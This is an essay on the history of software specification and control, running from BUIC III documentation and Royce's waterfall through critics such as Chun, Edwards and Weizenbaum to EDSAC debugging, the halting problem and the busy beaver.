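The Air Force first applied these rules to programs on a broad scale in BUIC III (Backup Interceptor Control), a backup for SAGE. SDC started work under the contract in July 1965. Its staff wrote a Part I specification of what each program had to do and a Part II describing the program as built. Officials reviewed the designs, inspected the Part II documents and attended formal tests.

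Between March 1966 and December 1968, the Part I specifications went through 116 changes that required Air Force approval and 239 smaller ones. Searle and colleagues also counted the replacement pages for the two largest programs.

| Program | Pages in 1966 | Pages in 1968 | Replacement pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 2,192 | 2,046 | 5,762 |
| Exercises and training | 898 | 866 | 2,682 |

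SDC therefore issued between two and a half and three replacement pages for every original page. This count may overstate how much SDC rewrote, because a page with one altered number counts the same as a new page. Nearly half of the larger changes came from identifiable organisations outside SDC, largely because the equipment and systems connected to BUIC III were changing. SDC could not have prevented those changes by planning its own work better.

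The staff's records showed which change belonged in which version of the air-defence program, even when three versions, each with different corrections, were in use or under development. Searle and colleagues concluded that the rules were sound and blamed most of the problems on inexperience. They worked for SDC and belonged to the group that had helped to draft the rules, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but many of their figures are unflattering. The figures support the claim that managers could control how the specification changed even though they could not settle it in advance, which is more modest than what the Department of Defense had claimed in 1963.

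The tests went less well. SDC planned to check about 2,500 separate responses of the air-defence program in small sessions before the final tests. The staff rehearsed most of these sessions, which made them more like demonstrations than tests, and the unrehearsed sessions often failed. The staff still had 450 responses to check when the final tests began, and the Air Force eventually waived the last 110.

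Some of the trouble was with speed and storage, which people had found hard to judge on paper. SDC had planned to write new parts of the air-defence program in the programming language JOVIAL, but the code took up too much memory, so the programmers used machine language instead. The program also took longer to complete each cycle than the specification allowed. A design review found this problem, but the first version was still too slow when it reached its final tests.

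### Royce and the waterfall

In *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), Winston Royce explained why people discover such problems so late. He had worked on software for planning space missions and analysing their results. He thought analysis and coding were enough for a small program that would be used by the people who wrote it, but he drew a sequence of seven steps for a large one: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operation.

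Royce wrote that carrying out this sequence in its simple form "is risky and invites failure", though people later often cited his paper as a recommendation of it. They called the sequence the "waterfall", a word Royce did not use. A team finds out how fast a program runs and how much storage it uses only when it tests the program, near the end. If the results are unacceptable, the team may need to change the design so much that the program no longer meets its requirements. The work then restarts, and Royce warned that the schedule or the cost could double.

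Royce still considered the approach "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions. Designers should divide up storage and running time before the detailed analysis starts. The team should document the design thoroughly and plan its tests carefully. The customer should make formal commitments at several points before delivery. If the program is of a new kind, the team should build it twice and deliver the second version. For a thirty-month project, he suggested spending ten months on the first version, the pilot.

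The pilot has the same purpose as the SAGE prototype. It lets people measure what they would otherwise have to guess, and Royce thought guesses about program design were "invariably and seriously optimistic".

His other advice gives managers more control. He called for "ruthless enforcement of documentation requirements". If a project's documents were in a bad state, he recommended replacing its managers and stopping all other work until the documents were up to standard. He estimated that a buyer could control a $5 million hardware purchase with a 30-page specification, but would need about 1,500 pages for $5 million of software.

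Royce also wanted every logical path through a program tested at least once, though he knew that some people thought this nearly impossible. If he meant every complete route from start to finish, they were right about large programs, which have too many routes to test, just as Babbage's cards allowed too many for a few trials to cover.

The Air Force was already using the system of staged documents and reviews in BUIC III, so Royce did not originate it. In 1968 the Department of Defense issued directives that led to common standards for controlling specifications in all its agencies. In 1985 it issued DOD-STD-2167, which divided software development into requirements analysis, design, coding and testing, with formal reviews along the way.

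Officials had practical reasons to keep the stages despite Benington's and Royce's warnings. They had to compare bids, agree on prices and decide whether a contractor had earned its money, and approved documents made this easier. Planning for a pilot version made it hard to fix a price at the start, because the pilot might show that the requirements were wrong. In 1987 an advisory group led by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, urged the department to have contractors build prototypes before it settled the specifications. A 1994 standard, MIL-STD-498, explicitly allowed contractors to build a system in successive versions.

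### The NATO conference of 1968

By the late 1960s computer manufacturers were having similar trouble with their own large programs. In October 1968 more than fifty people met in Garmisch, West Germany, for a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. Naur and Randell (1969), in *Software Engineering*, report that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation, because it implied that software makers needed the kind of theory and practical discipline that other engineers already had.

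One participant said that OS/360 had taken at least 5,000 person-years, almost forty times Benington's estimate for a program of 100,000 instructions. R. M. Graham of MIT compared the builders of large systems to the Wright brothers, who would build an airplane, "push it off the cliff, let it crash, and start over again". But J. N. Buxton, a professor at the University of Warwick, said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Ken Kolence, who had founded a software company, saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs and thought the great difficulties were in certain large systems that people did not know how to build.

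E. E. David of Bell Laboratories said that estimates for software similar to earlier work were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent, but that new kinds of software involved risks nobody could calculate. This fits the history of SAGE, where the first version was a year late and later modifications were at most weeks late. A. G. Fraser described a project in which the team used the product of each stage before designing the next. In both cases, people planned more successfully once they had experience with a working program.

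Participants at the conference also discussed how managers could measure programmers' output. One of them, Harr, gave figures for an electronic telephone exchange. Programmers working on its operational programs produced about 515 words of code per person-year, while those working on a compiler produced about 2,230. Differences between the programs probably account for much of this gap, so a manager could not fairly compare two programmers without knowing what each was writing.

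Haigh found the phrase "software crisis" only once in the conference's report, in an aside by the editors, although many histories say that the conference declared one. He argues that the phrase spread mainly after 1972, when Edsger Dijkstra, in his Turing Award lecture, described the meeting as the first open admission of the crisis. Complaints about late and faulty software were much older, and Haigh cites a list of failures from 1961. He also notes that the report never mentions SAGE, one of the largest programming projects anyone had attempted.

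### What historians make of the crisis

Ensmenger and Aspray interpret the software crisis as a problem of labour. A 1967 study found that the United States had 100,000 programmers and immediately needed at least 50,000 more. An early study at IBM suggested that the best programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones, but employers did not know how to identify them. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that high-level programming languages, structured programming and software engineering methods all reflect companies' worries about finding, training and managing programmers.

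The sociologist Philip Kraft had made a stronger claim in his 1977 book *Programmers and Managers*. He argued that managers used structured programming and similar methods to break the work into routine parts, so they could employ less skilled people and depend less on any one programmer.

Haigh objects that the Garmisch conference does not fit this story. Of its 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to the programming language Algol, for example by serving on its committees, writing compilers for it or designing languages based on it. None of the participants managed the programming of corporate applications such as payroll and accounting systems. Participants discussed OS/360 more than any other program, but nobody who had led the project was there. In Haigh's view, many of the leading participants were researchers who wanted to keep the Algol community together while it was splitting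 over a new version of the language.

A list of participants is good evidence of whose concerns shaped the meeting, but weaker evidence of why the phrase "software engineering" later became popular. Haigh accepts that by the 1980s the term covered project management, cost estimation and other subjects that were marginal in 1968, and he traces some of these to Cold War systems engineering and office administration. He also quotes Dijkstra's bitter 1993 remark that the term had been a "godsend" for managers. Haigh explains where the name came from, but the labour historians better explain why companies found it useful.

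However, Benington had described a system of stages, specifications and inspections twelve years before the Garmisch conference, so the labour historians date the change too late if they place its beginning there. Haigh quotes a passage in which Ensmenger and Aspray call the conference perhaps the earliest attempt to organise software production like manufacturing.

### Controlling machines and controlling programmers

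The evidence that managers wanted control over programmers is stronger in SDC's own documents than in the conference. Connelly and Osajima wrote openly in 1963 that documents helped ensure that programmers worked rigorously. On SAGE, programmers had to plan and document their debugging sessions beforehand, and they did not operate the computer themselves. Benington mentioned the programmers' inexperience and the shortage of computer time, so these rules had purposes besides discipline. Royce wrote that managers must first persuade developers to accept the extra steps and then "enforce compliance".

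Historians know much less about how programmers felt. Ensmenger and Aspray caution that most of the surviving literature takes the employers' side and describes ideals more than actual practice. The report on BUIC III, a rare exception, records that many programmers came to see the formal tests as "monstrous and artificial barriers" to finishing the program.

Managers can control how programmers work and still not control how the program behaves. At SDC, the staff wrote the required documents and attended the required reviews, but the air-defence program still ran too slowly. Smaller programs, at least, can be controlled with less management. Dijkstra recalled that his Algol compiler took eight months and less than three person-years, without the elaborate management of a project like SAGE.

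Programmers also differ from computers in that they may notice a mistake in a specification and ask about it, which helped these projects. SDC relied on this in its work for Strategic Air Command, where programmers had to look for inconsistencies in the requirements and resolve them with the people who wrote the requirements before designing anything. Benington's programmers found more inconsistencies when they wrote the code. If they had followed their specifications as literally as the computer followed their programs, they would have built those mistakes into the system.

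## The view that full control was a story told about code

Several critics of computing have argued that nobody ever had total control over computers. In their view, people told themselves a flattering story about written commands, leaving out the machinery that executes the commands and the workers who make that possible.

### Commands and their results

In *On “Sourcery,” or Code as Fetish*, the media theorist Wendy Chun (2008) argues that people treat a written software command as if it were already its result. When they talk about what a line of source code does, they conflate the text a programmer writes, the machine instructions another program makes from it, and what happens when the computer executes them. Chun thinks the word "program" encourages this, because as it changed from a verb to a noun, a process in time came to look like a text in space.

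She finds the same wish in Dijkstra's letter against the go to statement, which asked programmers to make a program's text match what happens when it runs. But Dijkstra acknowledged the gap between the two. He wrote about it because he knew programmers had trouble with it, and he wanted to narrow it.

Chun's technical argument responds to the theorist Alexander Galloway, who had claimed that source code is logically equivalent to its machine version, just as the same number can be written in base 2 or base 16. Her counterexample is adding 1 and 2 on a PowerPC processor. The processor has to load 1 into one register (a small store), load 2 into another, add them into a third and copy the result to memory. When the source code is translated, somebody or some program has to choose the registers and the memory location, which the source code doesn't mention. Engineers must also time the circuits'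 signals carefully, because a logic gate briefly gives a false value when its input changes. Chun therefore argues that source code "only becomes source after the fact", once compilers, software libraries and chips have turned it into a running program.

Chun is right about the steps, but they do not show that programmers are wrong to treat the source code as the cause of what happens. She says the equivalence between source and compiled code depends on "a leap of faith". That is fair for most compilers, but users of CompCert need much less faith because its translation has been proved correct, though the proof does not cover the hardware.

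Chun expects programmers to reply that they already know source code cannot run by itself. She argues that people who know this still treat it as if it could, and she calls source code a fetish, an object that people credit with a power that comes from elsewhere. Her claim is therefore hard to test by asking programmers what they believe, but their habits are still evidence. Benington wanted his team to repeat every successful test after each change to the program, which people would not do if they confused a command with its result.

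### The women who set up ENIAC

In an earlier article, *On Software, or the Persistence of Visual Knowledge*, Chun connects programming with military command, where an order given is supposed to be as good as an order carried out. Most human computers during the Second World War were young women, and Chun suggests that programming began "when commands shifted from commanding a 'girl' to commanding a machine".

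Chun names the six women who planned and wired ENIAC's set-ups: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Elizabeth Snyder, Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff. They started as "subprofessionals", and some had to gain further qualifications to keep their jobs. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, operated the machines. The codebreaker I. J. Good recalled that an analyst sat at the output of the Colossus machine and called out changes for a Wren to make. According to Chun, Turing called the Wrens "slaves", a word he also used for computing machines in 1947. Grace Hopper recalled that at Harvard, Aiken showed her Mark I and asked for the coefficients of a mathematical series by Thursday. She answered "Yes, Sir", without knowing what was going on.

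This evidence is mostly anecdotes from people looking back. Chun prints a photograph of a man at a desk with a woman operating the machine, but warns that it is not representative, because ENIAC's women worked in pairs. She stresses that they did more than follow instructions. Snyder dreamed the solution to a fault in the shell-trajectory program, and later devised an influential sorting method for the UNIVAC computer. Women also helped to convert ENIAC to its new style of programming and to decide how to divide storage between instructions and numbers.

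If the women worked out much of each set-up themselves, nobody had given them complete orders. This weakens the comparison between commanding a woman and commanding a machine, but it supports Chun's complaint that later accounts hid the women's contribution. She argues that programming's clerical beginnings were obscured as the work became a better-paid profession and men took many of the jobs.

The technical history of ENIAC contradicts her account of how programming got its name. The team first used "program" for what circuits did. According to *Where Code Comes From*, the word mainly meant a single operation set up on one of the machine's units. So it did not pass from orders given to women to orders given to a machine. But that history does not discuss the women operators, so it doesn't show how much their work resembled taking orders.

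Chun also traces the imperatives in programming languages to wartime command, but Lovelace and Henry Babbage had already used the language of command for the Analytical Engine in the nineteenth century. The Harvard Mark I supports Chun's claim better than ENIAC does, because the Navy had assigned Hopper to it and the laboratory wrote both coded orders for the machine and directions for its staff. Even there, the staff's directions were in ordinary sentences, because people could interpret them. Chun notes that machines could not, which made commanding them so difficult.

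### Babbage and the discipline of labour

Other critics trace the link between computing and command to Babbage and the factory system. The historian Simon Schaffer connected Babbage's engines with that system in a 1994 essay, "Babbage's Intelligence". More recently, Meredith Whittaker argued in *Origin Stories* that Babbage designed the engines as tools for automating and disciplining work.

Her best evidence is a French project to produce a huge set of mathematical tables after the Revolution. Its director, the engineer Gaspard de Prony, did not have enough mathematicians, so he applied Adam Smith's idea of the division of labour. A handful of mathematicians wrote the instructions, a middle group worked from them, and sixty to eighty clerks did the simplest calculations. Many of the clerks had been hairdressers who lost their aristocratic customers. Babbage wanted the Difference Engine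 to do the clerks' work. Menabrea thought the Analytical Engine could also replace the middle group.

Babbage explained his reasoning in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), which he wrote after touring factories. He argued that once people reduce each process to using a simple tool, they can make a machine by connecting the tools to one source of power. Dividing a job also saves wages, because the employer doesn't have to pay a highly skilled worker to do the easy parts. He praised machines as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents".

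An employer who divides a job in this way must first describe every part of it. On Whittaker's reading, complete specification was therefore used to manage people before it was used to instruct machines. De Prony's tables support her reading, and so does Babbage's book, which discusses them.

Whittaker's claim about printing is weaker. Babbage insisted that the engines print their results, and she calls this "unequivocally" a way to watch the workmen who would operate them, although she accepts that it also helps to find errors. Babbage's stated reasons were about errors, and he was willing to mention surveillance when he wanted it, as with the "tell-tale", a clock that showed an owner when a worker had missed his duties.

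Whittaker also argues that factory owners borrowed their methods of control from plantations that used enslaved workers, and that Babbage's engines repeated those methods, "knowingly or not". Historians have shown that plantation manuals and account books circulated in Britain. But Whittaker acknowledges that Babbage wrote much less about slavery than about rebellious British workers. The document she discusses at greatest length is a note in one of his later books that refers to testimony in a December 1835 magazine article. The note suggests that Babbage followed the debate about slavery, but the article could not have influenced his work on the Difference Engine or his book on manufactures, because both came earlier.

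### The closed world

During the Cold War, generals and defence officials wanted control from a distance. In *The Closed World*, the historian Paul Edwards (1996) uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, technologies and practices that supported a vision of centrally controlled, automated military power. Computers made it possible to build enormous control systems. They also encouraged people to think of world politics as a system that experts could model and manage.

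Edwards's opening example is Operation Igloo White, in which the US Air Force used aircraft and computers to try to stop supplies from moving along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. It ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost nearly $1 billion a year. The Air Force scattered sensors disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings along the trail to detect engine noise, body heat, movement and the smell of urine. Signals appeared as moving white "worms" on screens at a centre in Thailand. Computers there worked out each worm's direction and speed, staff radioed the position to jets, and the jets' computers guided them to the right square on the map. The centre could also release the bombs. The process usually took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

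Officials claimed the operation had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee reported that the Air Force had claimed to have destroyed far more trucks the previous year than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with recordings of trucks and bags of urine. In 1972 the communist forces still launched a major offensive with tanks and artillery.

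As far as this account shows, the computers followed their programs, tracking signals and sending planes to where they originated. The designers had assumed that the signals would come from trucks and soldiers, and their opponents had a strong incentive to make that assumption false. The early-warning radar that detected the moon in 1960 also had a faulty model of the world, but that error didn't involve deliberate deception.

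The gap between the official claims and the results is well documented. Edwards's larger thesis, that one way of thinking joined air defence, nuclear strategy, budgeting and psychology, depends more on interpretation. For example, he compares Igloo White with the budgeting system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in the 1960s, and quotes the historian Gregory Palmer, who called the budgeting system "a closed system, rationally ordered to produce carefully defined outputs". But Palmer was describing the system in its pure form, and Edwards reports Palmer's view that it often served more as a rule of thumb or an ideal.

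Using computers to control other things is also different from having control over the computers themselves. A general may expect a computer to help him direct a war without having an opinion on whether its programmers can foresee everything it will do. SAGE was exactly the kind of system Edwards describes, and Benington, who worked on it, still doubted that anyone could test such a program thoroughly. The armed forces also did not simply impose their idea of command on engineers. The Computer History Museum's speaker page *Paul Edwards* includes his remark that SAGE began among academic scientists and engineers and not with military imperatives, though military money and world events drove it on.

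### The programmer as lawgiver

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw the desire for total control in programmers themselves. He had become well known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), he called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver" and wrote that no emperor or stage director had ever had such obedient troops or actors.

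He thought this power corrupted some people. He described dishevelled young men who worked at the computer for twenty or thirty hours straight and could hardly bear to leave it. Such a programmer knows he can make the computer do anything he wants, but he constantly sees that he has failed. An engineer can blame a failure on something nobody knew about nature, but the programmer made everything in his world, so any fault must be his own, and he can presumably find and undo it. After each failure, he therefore goes back to the machine, still believing in his power.

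This is a good explanation of how the ideal could survive so many faulty programs. The computer really does obey the programmer, so he concludes that he must be able to understand his program fully. Weizenbaum did not think he could if he built it by patching. Such a programmer patches a failing part until the trouble goes away, then adds new features, which cause other parts to fail. Without a general theory of the whole, he can discover how its parts affect each other only "piecemeal and by experiment".

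Weizenbaum distinguished the compulsive programmer from the ordinary professional, who plans the work, discusses it with others and documents the result. A year earlier, however, Weizenbaum (1975) had written that he saw "no discontinuity" between the compulsive programmer's motives and those of modern scientists and technologists in general. He was in a good position to observe programmers, but he gives no interviews or counts, so his account does not establish how common the attitude was.

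His book also contains a humbler view of programming, in a passage that his grandchild Natalie quotes in a blog post. Writing a program still means making laws for an imaginary world, but the designer rarely understands that world well enough to get the laws right the first time. People write programs "in order to come to understand", and the computer is a "merciless critic" of what they only thought they understood.

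His student Ronni Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, examined what happens when people depend on programs they cannot understand. She argued that whether a system is comprehensible depends on who needs to understand it and why. Airline clerks may find a reservation system clear, while the analysts who must modify it are baffled. People who cannot check a system's output end up trusting it, and responsibility fades. She quoted Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that no human being is responsible any longer for "what the machine says". She thought program proof and structured programming could make the program easier to understand, but not the larger system of people and machines around it.

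*The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum's work, quotes him as saying that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". A program that calculates the orbits of planets, for instance, can rely on Newton's laws. The air-defence programs of the 1960s had no comparable theory to rely on, because much of what they had to do came from separate decisions about equipment and tactics, which kept changing.

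### Five cultures of programming

In his 2025 history, Petricek instead finds five cultures of programming, which disagree about what a program is and how people should deal with errors. He introduces them through an expensive failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm.

On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new trading software that had been installed on only seven of its eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. On the eighth server the setting still switched it on, and Power Peg no longer checked properly whether it had sent enough orders. Staff suspected the new software and restored the previous version, which started Power Peg on all eight servers. In 45 minutes the firm received 212 orders, made 4 million trades and lost $440 million.

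| Culture | Main source of control | Reaction to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Proof that a program is correct | Prove properties of financial software |
| Engineering | Tools and practices that make mistakes rarer and less serious | Automate installation and remove unused code |
| Managerial | Rules, procedures and supervision | Require limits on risk and human oversight |
| Hacker | Individual skill and direct contact with the machine | Surprise that someone other than the programmer installed the software |
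| Humanistic | Human judgement about what programs are for | Doubt whether fully automated trading benefits society |

The first three reactions come from a conference talk, a programmer's blog post and an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Petricek wrote the last two himself, supposing what hackers and humanists would probably think. He also points out that proving the trading software correct would not have been enough, because someone had left out a server.

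His scheme suggests that each critic mistook one culture for the whole of computing. Chun's example of Dijkstra belongs to the mathematical culture, McNamara's budgets to the managerial one, and Weizenbaum's young men to the hacker one. All five cultures can accept that Knight Capital's computers followed their instructions, but they differ over foresight and complete specification. Mathematicians and managers want people to write down what a program must do, while engineers expect mistakes and try to limit the damage. *Cultures of making and relating* (2026), a response to the book, describes programming in the hacker culture as a conversation with a running machine, which implies that programmers don't know in advance how the conversation will go.

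Chun also quotes von Neumann's claim that a suitable network can carry out anything people can put "completely and unambiguously" into words, and writes that by the 1960s this looked increasingly naive. People found complete descriptions so difficult that they began to work out problems interactively with the computer. This difficulty does not strictly refute von Neumann's claim, because the claim does not specify how much people can describe completely.

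Petricek acknowledges that the cultures are "a post hoc construction" made to explain his examples, and that many pioneers combined several of them. In a separate paper he identified four major cultures, leaving out the humanistic one, so the number five is weak evidence. The disagreements behind it are easier to document, since McCarthy wanted to abolish debugging while Benington relied on tests.

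### What archives could settle

Historians would first have to decide whether a dominant ideal is one that most people in computing believed in or one that funders required everyone else to follow. Records of American military software already support calling the ideal dominant in the second sense, because the Air Force required complete specifications from its contractors even though SDC and MITRE had objected.

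Historians could check whether this was typical by comparing contracts, training manuals and internal reports from banks, universities and computer makers in the same years. If one ideal dominated all these institutions, their documents should require complete specifications and treat unexpected behaviour as somebody's failure. Budgets that set aside money for learning from early versions, or manuals that encouraged programmers to experiment at the machine, would point to competing ideals. Penn's *Computing as sugar* quotes the historian Michael Mahoney, who argued in 2005 that the computer has no fixed nature and is "what we make of it". If he was right, historians cannot infer a single ideal from the machine's design and have to look for it in what people wrote and did.

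Private papers could also show whether people believed in full control or only promised it. In his 1956 paper, Benington left out the prototype his team had learned so much from. His letters and drafts from that year might show whether he wanted the method to look more orderly than it was, or just thought his audience would be more interested in the larger program.

The most useful records for ENIAC would be set-up diagrams with their corrections, logbooks and job descriptions. If mathematicians handed over finished diagrams and the women only plugged in the cables, Chun's comparison with military command would be much stronger. Corrections in the women's handwriting would weaken it, because they would show that the women wrote some of the instructions themselves.

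## Whether writing every instruction tells the author what will happen

In the 1957 edition of their textbook *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill told programmers that "every contingency must be foreseen". They were contrasting the machine with a human computer, who can sensibly extend the instructions when something unexpected comes up. Later in the book, they warned that a program rarely works the first time. Programmers had to foresee every case because the machine only followed its instructions, but Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill knew from experience that programmers often failed to do so.

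### The discovery of debugging

They had learned this at the University of Cambridge, where Maurice Wilkes's group built EDSAC, a stored-program computer that first ran on 6 May 1949. According to *Paradigms Past* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1999), its first programs, which printed squares and prime numbers, ran flawlessly. Cox (2008), in *The Discovery of Debugging*, shows from the machine's log that this is wrong. The entry for 7 May reads "Table of primes attempted — programme incorrect", and a correct version first ran two days later.

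In a memoir passage that Cox quotes, Wilkes recalls walking between the EDSAC room and the tape-punching equipment in about June 1949 when he realised that he would spend "a good part of the remainder of my life" finding errors in his own programs. In the blog post *Debugging had to be discovered!*, Diomidis Spinellis describes finding a recording of a 1979 talk in which Wilkes tells much the same story. Wilkes gave both accounts decades later, but a paper tape from 1949 supports them.

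*The Airy Tape* (Campbell-Kelly, 1990) examines this tape, which holds an undebugged program that Wilkes wrote to solve the Airy equation, y″ = xy. Campbell-Kelly believes the program was the first substantial application written for any stored-program computer. Dr. Dobb's Journal reports 20 mistakes in its 126 lines. In one place the tape had a V instead of a U. Wilkes had written some instructions in outline and forgotten to complete them. Others were missing or in the wrong order.

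One error went unnoticed for 41 years. According to Cox, the program used a single-precision number where it needed a double-precision one. EDSAC had short numbers of 17 binary digits and long numbers of 35. Herbert (2022) explains in *Programming the EDSAC* that a programmer chose between them by ending an order with F or D.

Some of these mistakes are better evidence about foresight than others. When the tape has a V instead of a U, the machine executes something the author never meant to write, and better proofreading would solve the problem. The precision error is better evidence because a programmer can read such an order many times and still not see what it will do to the result.

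Wilkes apparently checked neither his program nor the punched tape, so the tape is better evidence of how little trouble he expected than of what a careful programmer could achieve. Goldstine and von Neumann were much more careful with the programs in their 1947 report. But according to a mailing-list post by a reader named Chuck, Barry Fagin and Dale Skrein ran those programs on a simulated computer 65 years later and found a few errors.

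Even great care may not prevent mistakes. If Wilkes had made only a twentieth as many, he would have averaged one in every 126 lines. If mistakes occur independently, a 126-line program would then have had about a 37% chance of containing none.

Peter Naur, who later co-edited the report of the 1968 NATO conference, was a young astronomer when he ran his first EDSAC program on 7 March 1951. Naur (1980), in *Impressions of the Early Days of Programming*, recalls that it printed a few meaningless characters and that he suggested the machine might be at fault, which was reasonable because EDSAC's store often failed. Eric Mutch, a member of the laboratory's staff, ran the program again and got exactly the same output, whereas an intermittent fault would probably have produced something different. Mutch then looked at the program text and soon saw that Naur had misunderstood the orders for input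 and output.

### What the Cambridge group built

At first, a programmer looking for an error sat at EDSAC's control desk, ran the program one order at a time and watched the contents of the store on a monitor. The EDSAC group called this "peeping". *In Praise of ‘Wilkes, Wheeler, and Gill’*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as prohibitively wasteful because nobody else could use the machine in the meantime.

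David Wheeler, Wilkes's research student, wrote a "post-mortem routine" to replace it. After a program failed, this routine printed part of the store, and the programmer could take the printout away to study. A refined version printed only the orders and numbers that had changed during the run.

A post-mortem shows only the machine's state when the program stopped. Stanley Gill, another research student, devised a routine that executed the faulty program and printed a record, or "trace", as it went. Herbert reproduces part of a trace from a program that prints reciprocals. One line reads STATATAG, where S means subtract, T transfer to the store, A add and G jump if the result is negative. The line ends there because the machine jumped to another part of the program. A programmer can compare the trace with the steps they intended and find where the two differ. Tracing slowed a program down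 considerably, so Wilkes and colleagues thought it best for short programs with complicated jumps.

The group also tried to prevent errors by testing each subroutine before adding it to the library, which eventually held more than 100. Naur used many of the subroutines and always found that they worked correctly. The worst fault he found was two unnecessary instructions that slowed one down.

The textbook's checklist for new code included checking that no two subroutines occupy the same part of the store and that each loop runs the right number of times. A second competent programmer could catch many errors, but a second check usually took too much time to be worthwhile. Programmers who found a mistake were to change as little as possible, because any rewriting was likely to introduce new ones. They also had to check the numbers of a program that seemed to work, since a mistake can make the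 results wrong without changing the order in which the steps run.

Babbage had expected three or four trial cases to be enough. The Cambridge group needed a set of tools, most of which work by running the program and examining what happens. They needed these tools because programmers could not see every consequence of a program by reading it.

This evidence doesn't show that foresight is impossible. Wilkes could have been more careful, and the group did get its programs to work. Perhaps a programmer with enough patience and good enough tools could always find out beforehand what a program will do.

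### Will it stop?

One of Naur's mistakes shows why this is harder than it sounds. His first subroutine calculated x^(−3/2), which he needed for the gravitational pull between two bodies, by repeatedly improving an estimate. He programmed the machine to stop when two successive estimates were exactly equal. During a test over lunch they never were, and a colleague, J. C. P. Miller, watched the output and said "It swings!" In exact arithmetic the estimates keep getting closer to the answer, but a computer that rounds every result can end up alternating between two nearby values for ever.

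Miller recognised this pattern at a glance. Turing's work of the 1930s shows that nobody can write a program that does the same for every other program, though one would be very useful. His result is now usually stated in terms of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop when run on given data. No program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof is short. Suppose that someone has written such a program and called it H. Given the text of a program P and some data x, H always finishes and prints either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. Anyone who has H can use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

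- Use H to find out whether P stops when its data is its own text.
- If H prints "stops", go round an endless loop.
- If H prints "runs for ever", stop.

D can take its own text as input. If H then prints "stops", D runs for ever. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

The argument requires only that one program can be data for another, which is ordinary in a stored-program computer. It holds no matter how sophisticated H is or how long H takes.

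In 1950 Turing described the limit more cautiously than many people have since. He said that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but that another machine may be able to answer them. Suppose, for example, that H is never wrong but sometimes runs on without printing anything. When D starts on its own text, H cannot print either answer, because both would be false, so D waits forever. A person who knows that H is never wrong can work this out, although H cannot. The theorem therefore rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not identify a program whose behaviour nobody can ever know.

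Turing's result concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program running without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. In principle, someone could find out whether the program stops by running it for more steps than the machine has states. Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000, so this method is useless in practice.

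### Rice's theorem

People usually want to know more about a program than whether it stops. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same difficulty affects nearly every question about a program's results. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no program can always determine correctly whether a given program has it.

Meeting the specification of the summing program is one such property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n for every n. To find out whether some program P stops on data x, we could write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The new program gives the right sum for every n if P stops on x, and never reaches the addition if P runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to solve the halting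 problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A computer can easily count the instructions or check whether they include a multiplication. But no general method can determine a program's results from its text in every case.

### A table with ten entries

Even a small, uncontrived program can be hard to predict. The "busy beaver", a game the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, illustrates this. It uses Turing's abstract machines, which move along an endless tape of squares that each hold a 0 or a 1. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, a table lists which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. One entry may tell the machine to stop. A machine with five states and two symbols therefore needs a table of only ten entries.

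In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this one:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | Write 1, move right, stop | Write 0, move left, go to A |

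The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. Its first four steps write four 1s, and by the end of the seventh it has erased two of them. Anyone can continue from there with pencil and paper, but the machine stops only after 47,176,870 steps, which would take about a year and a half at one step a second.

The goal of Radó's game is to find S(n), the number of steps in the longest run of any n-state machine that eventually stops. A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No such program can exist, so people have to settle each value separately. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

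A modern computer can easily run Marxen and Buntrock's machine to the end. It took another 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, because the proof had to account for every possible machine. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) count 21 possibilities for each of the ten entries in a machine's table (two symbols times two directions times five next states, plus one for stopping), which gives 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. Leaving out redundant tables reduced this to 181,385,789 machines. For each, someone had to show that it stops within 47,176,870 steps or that it never stops.

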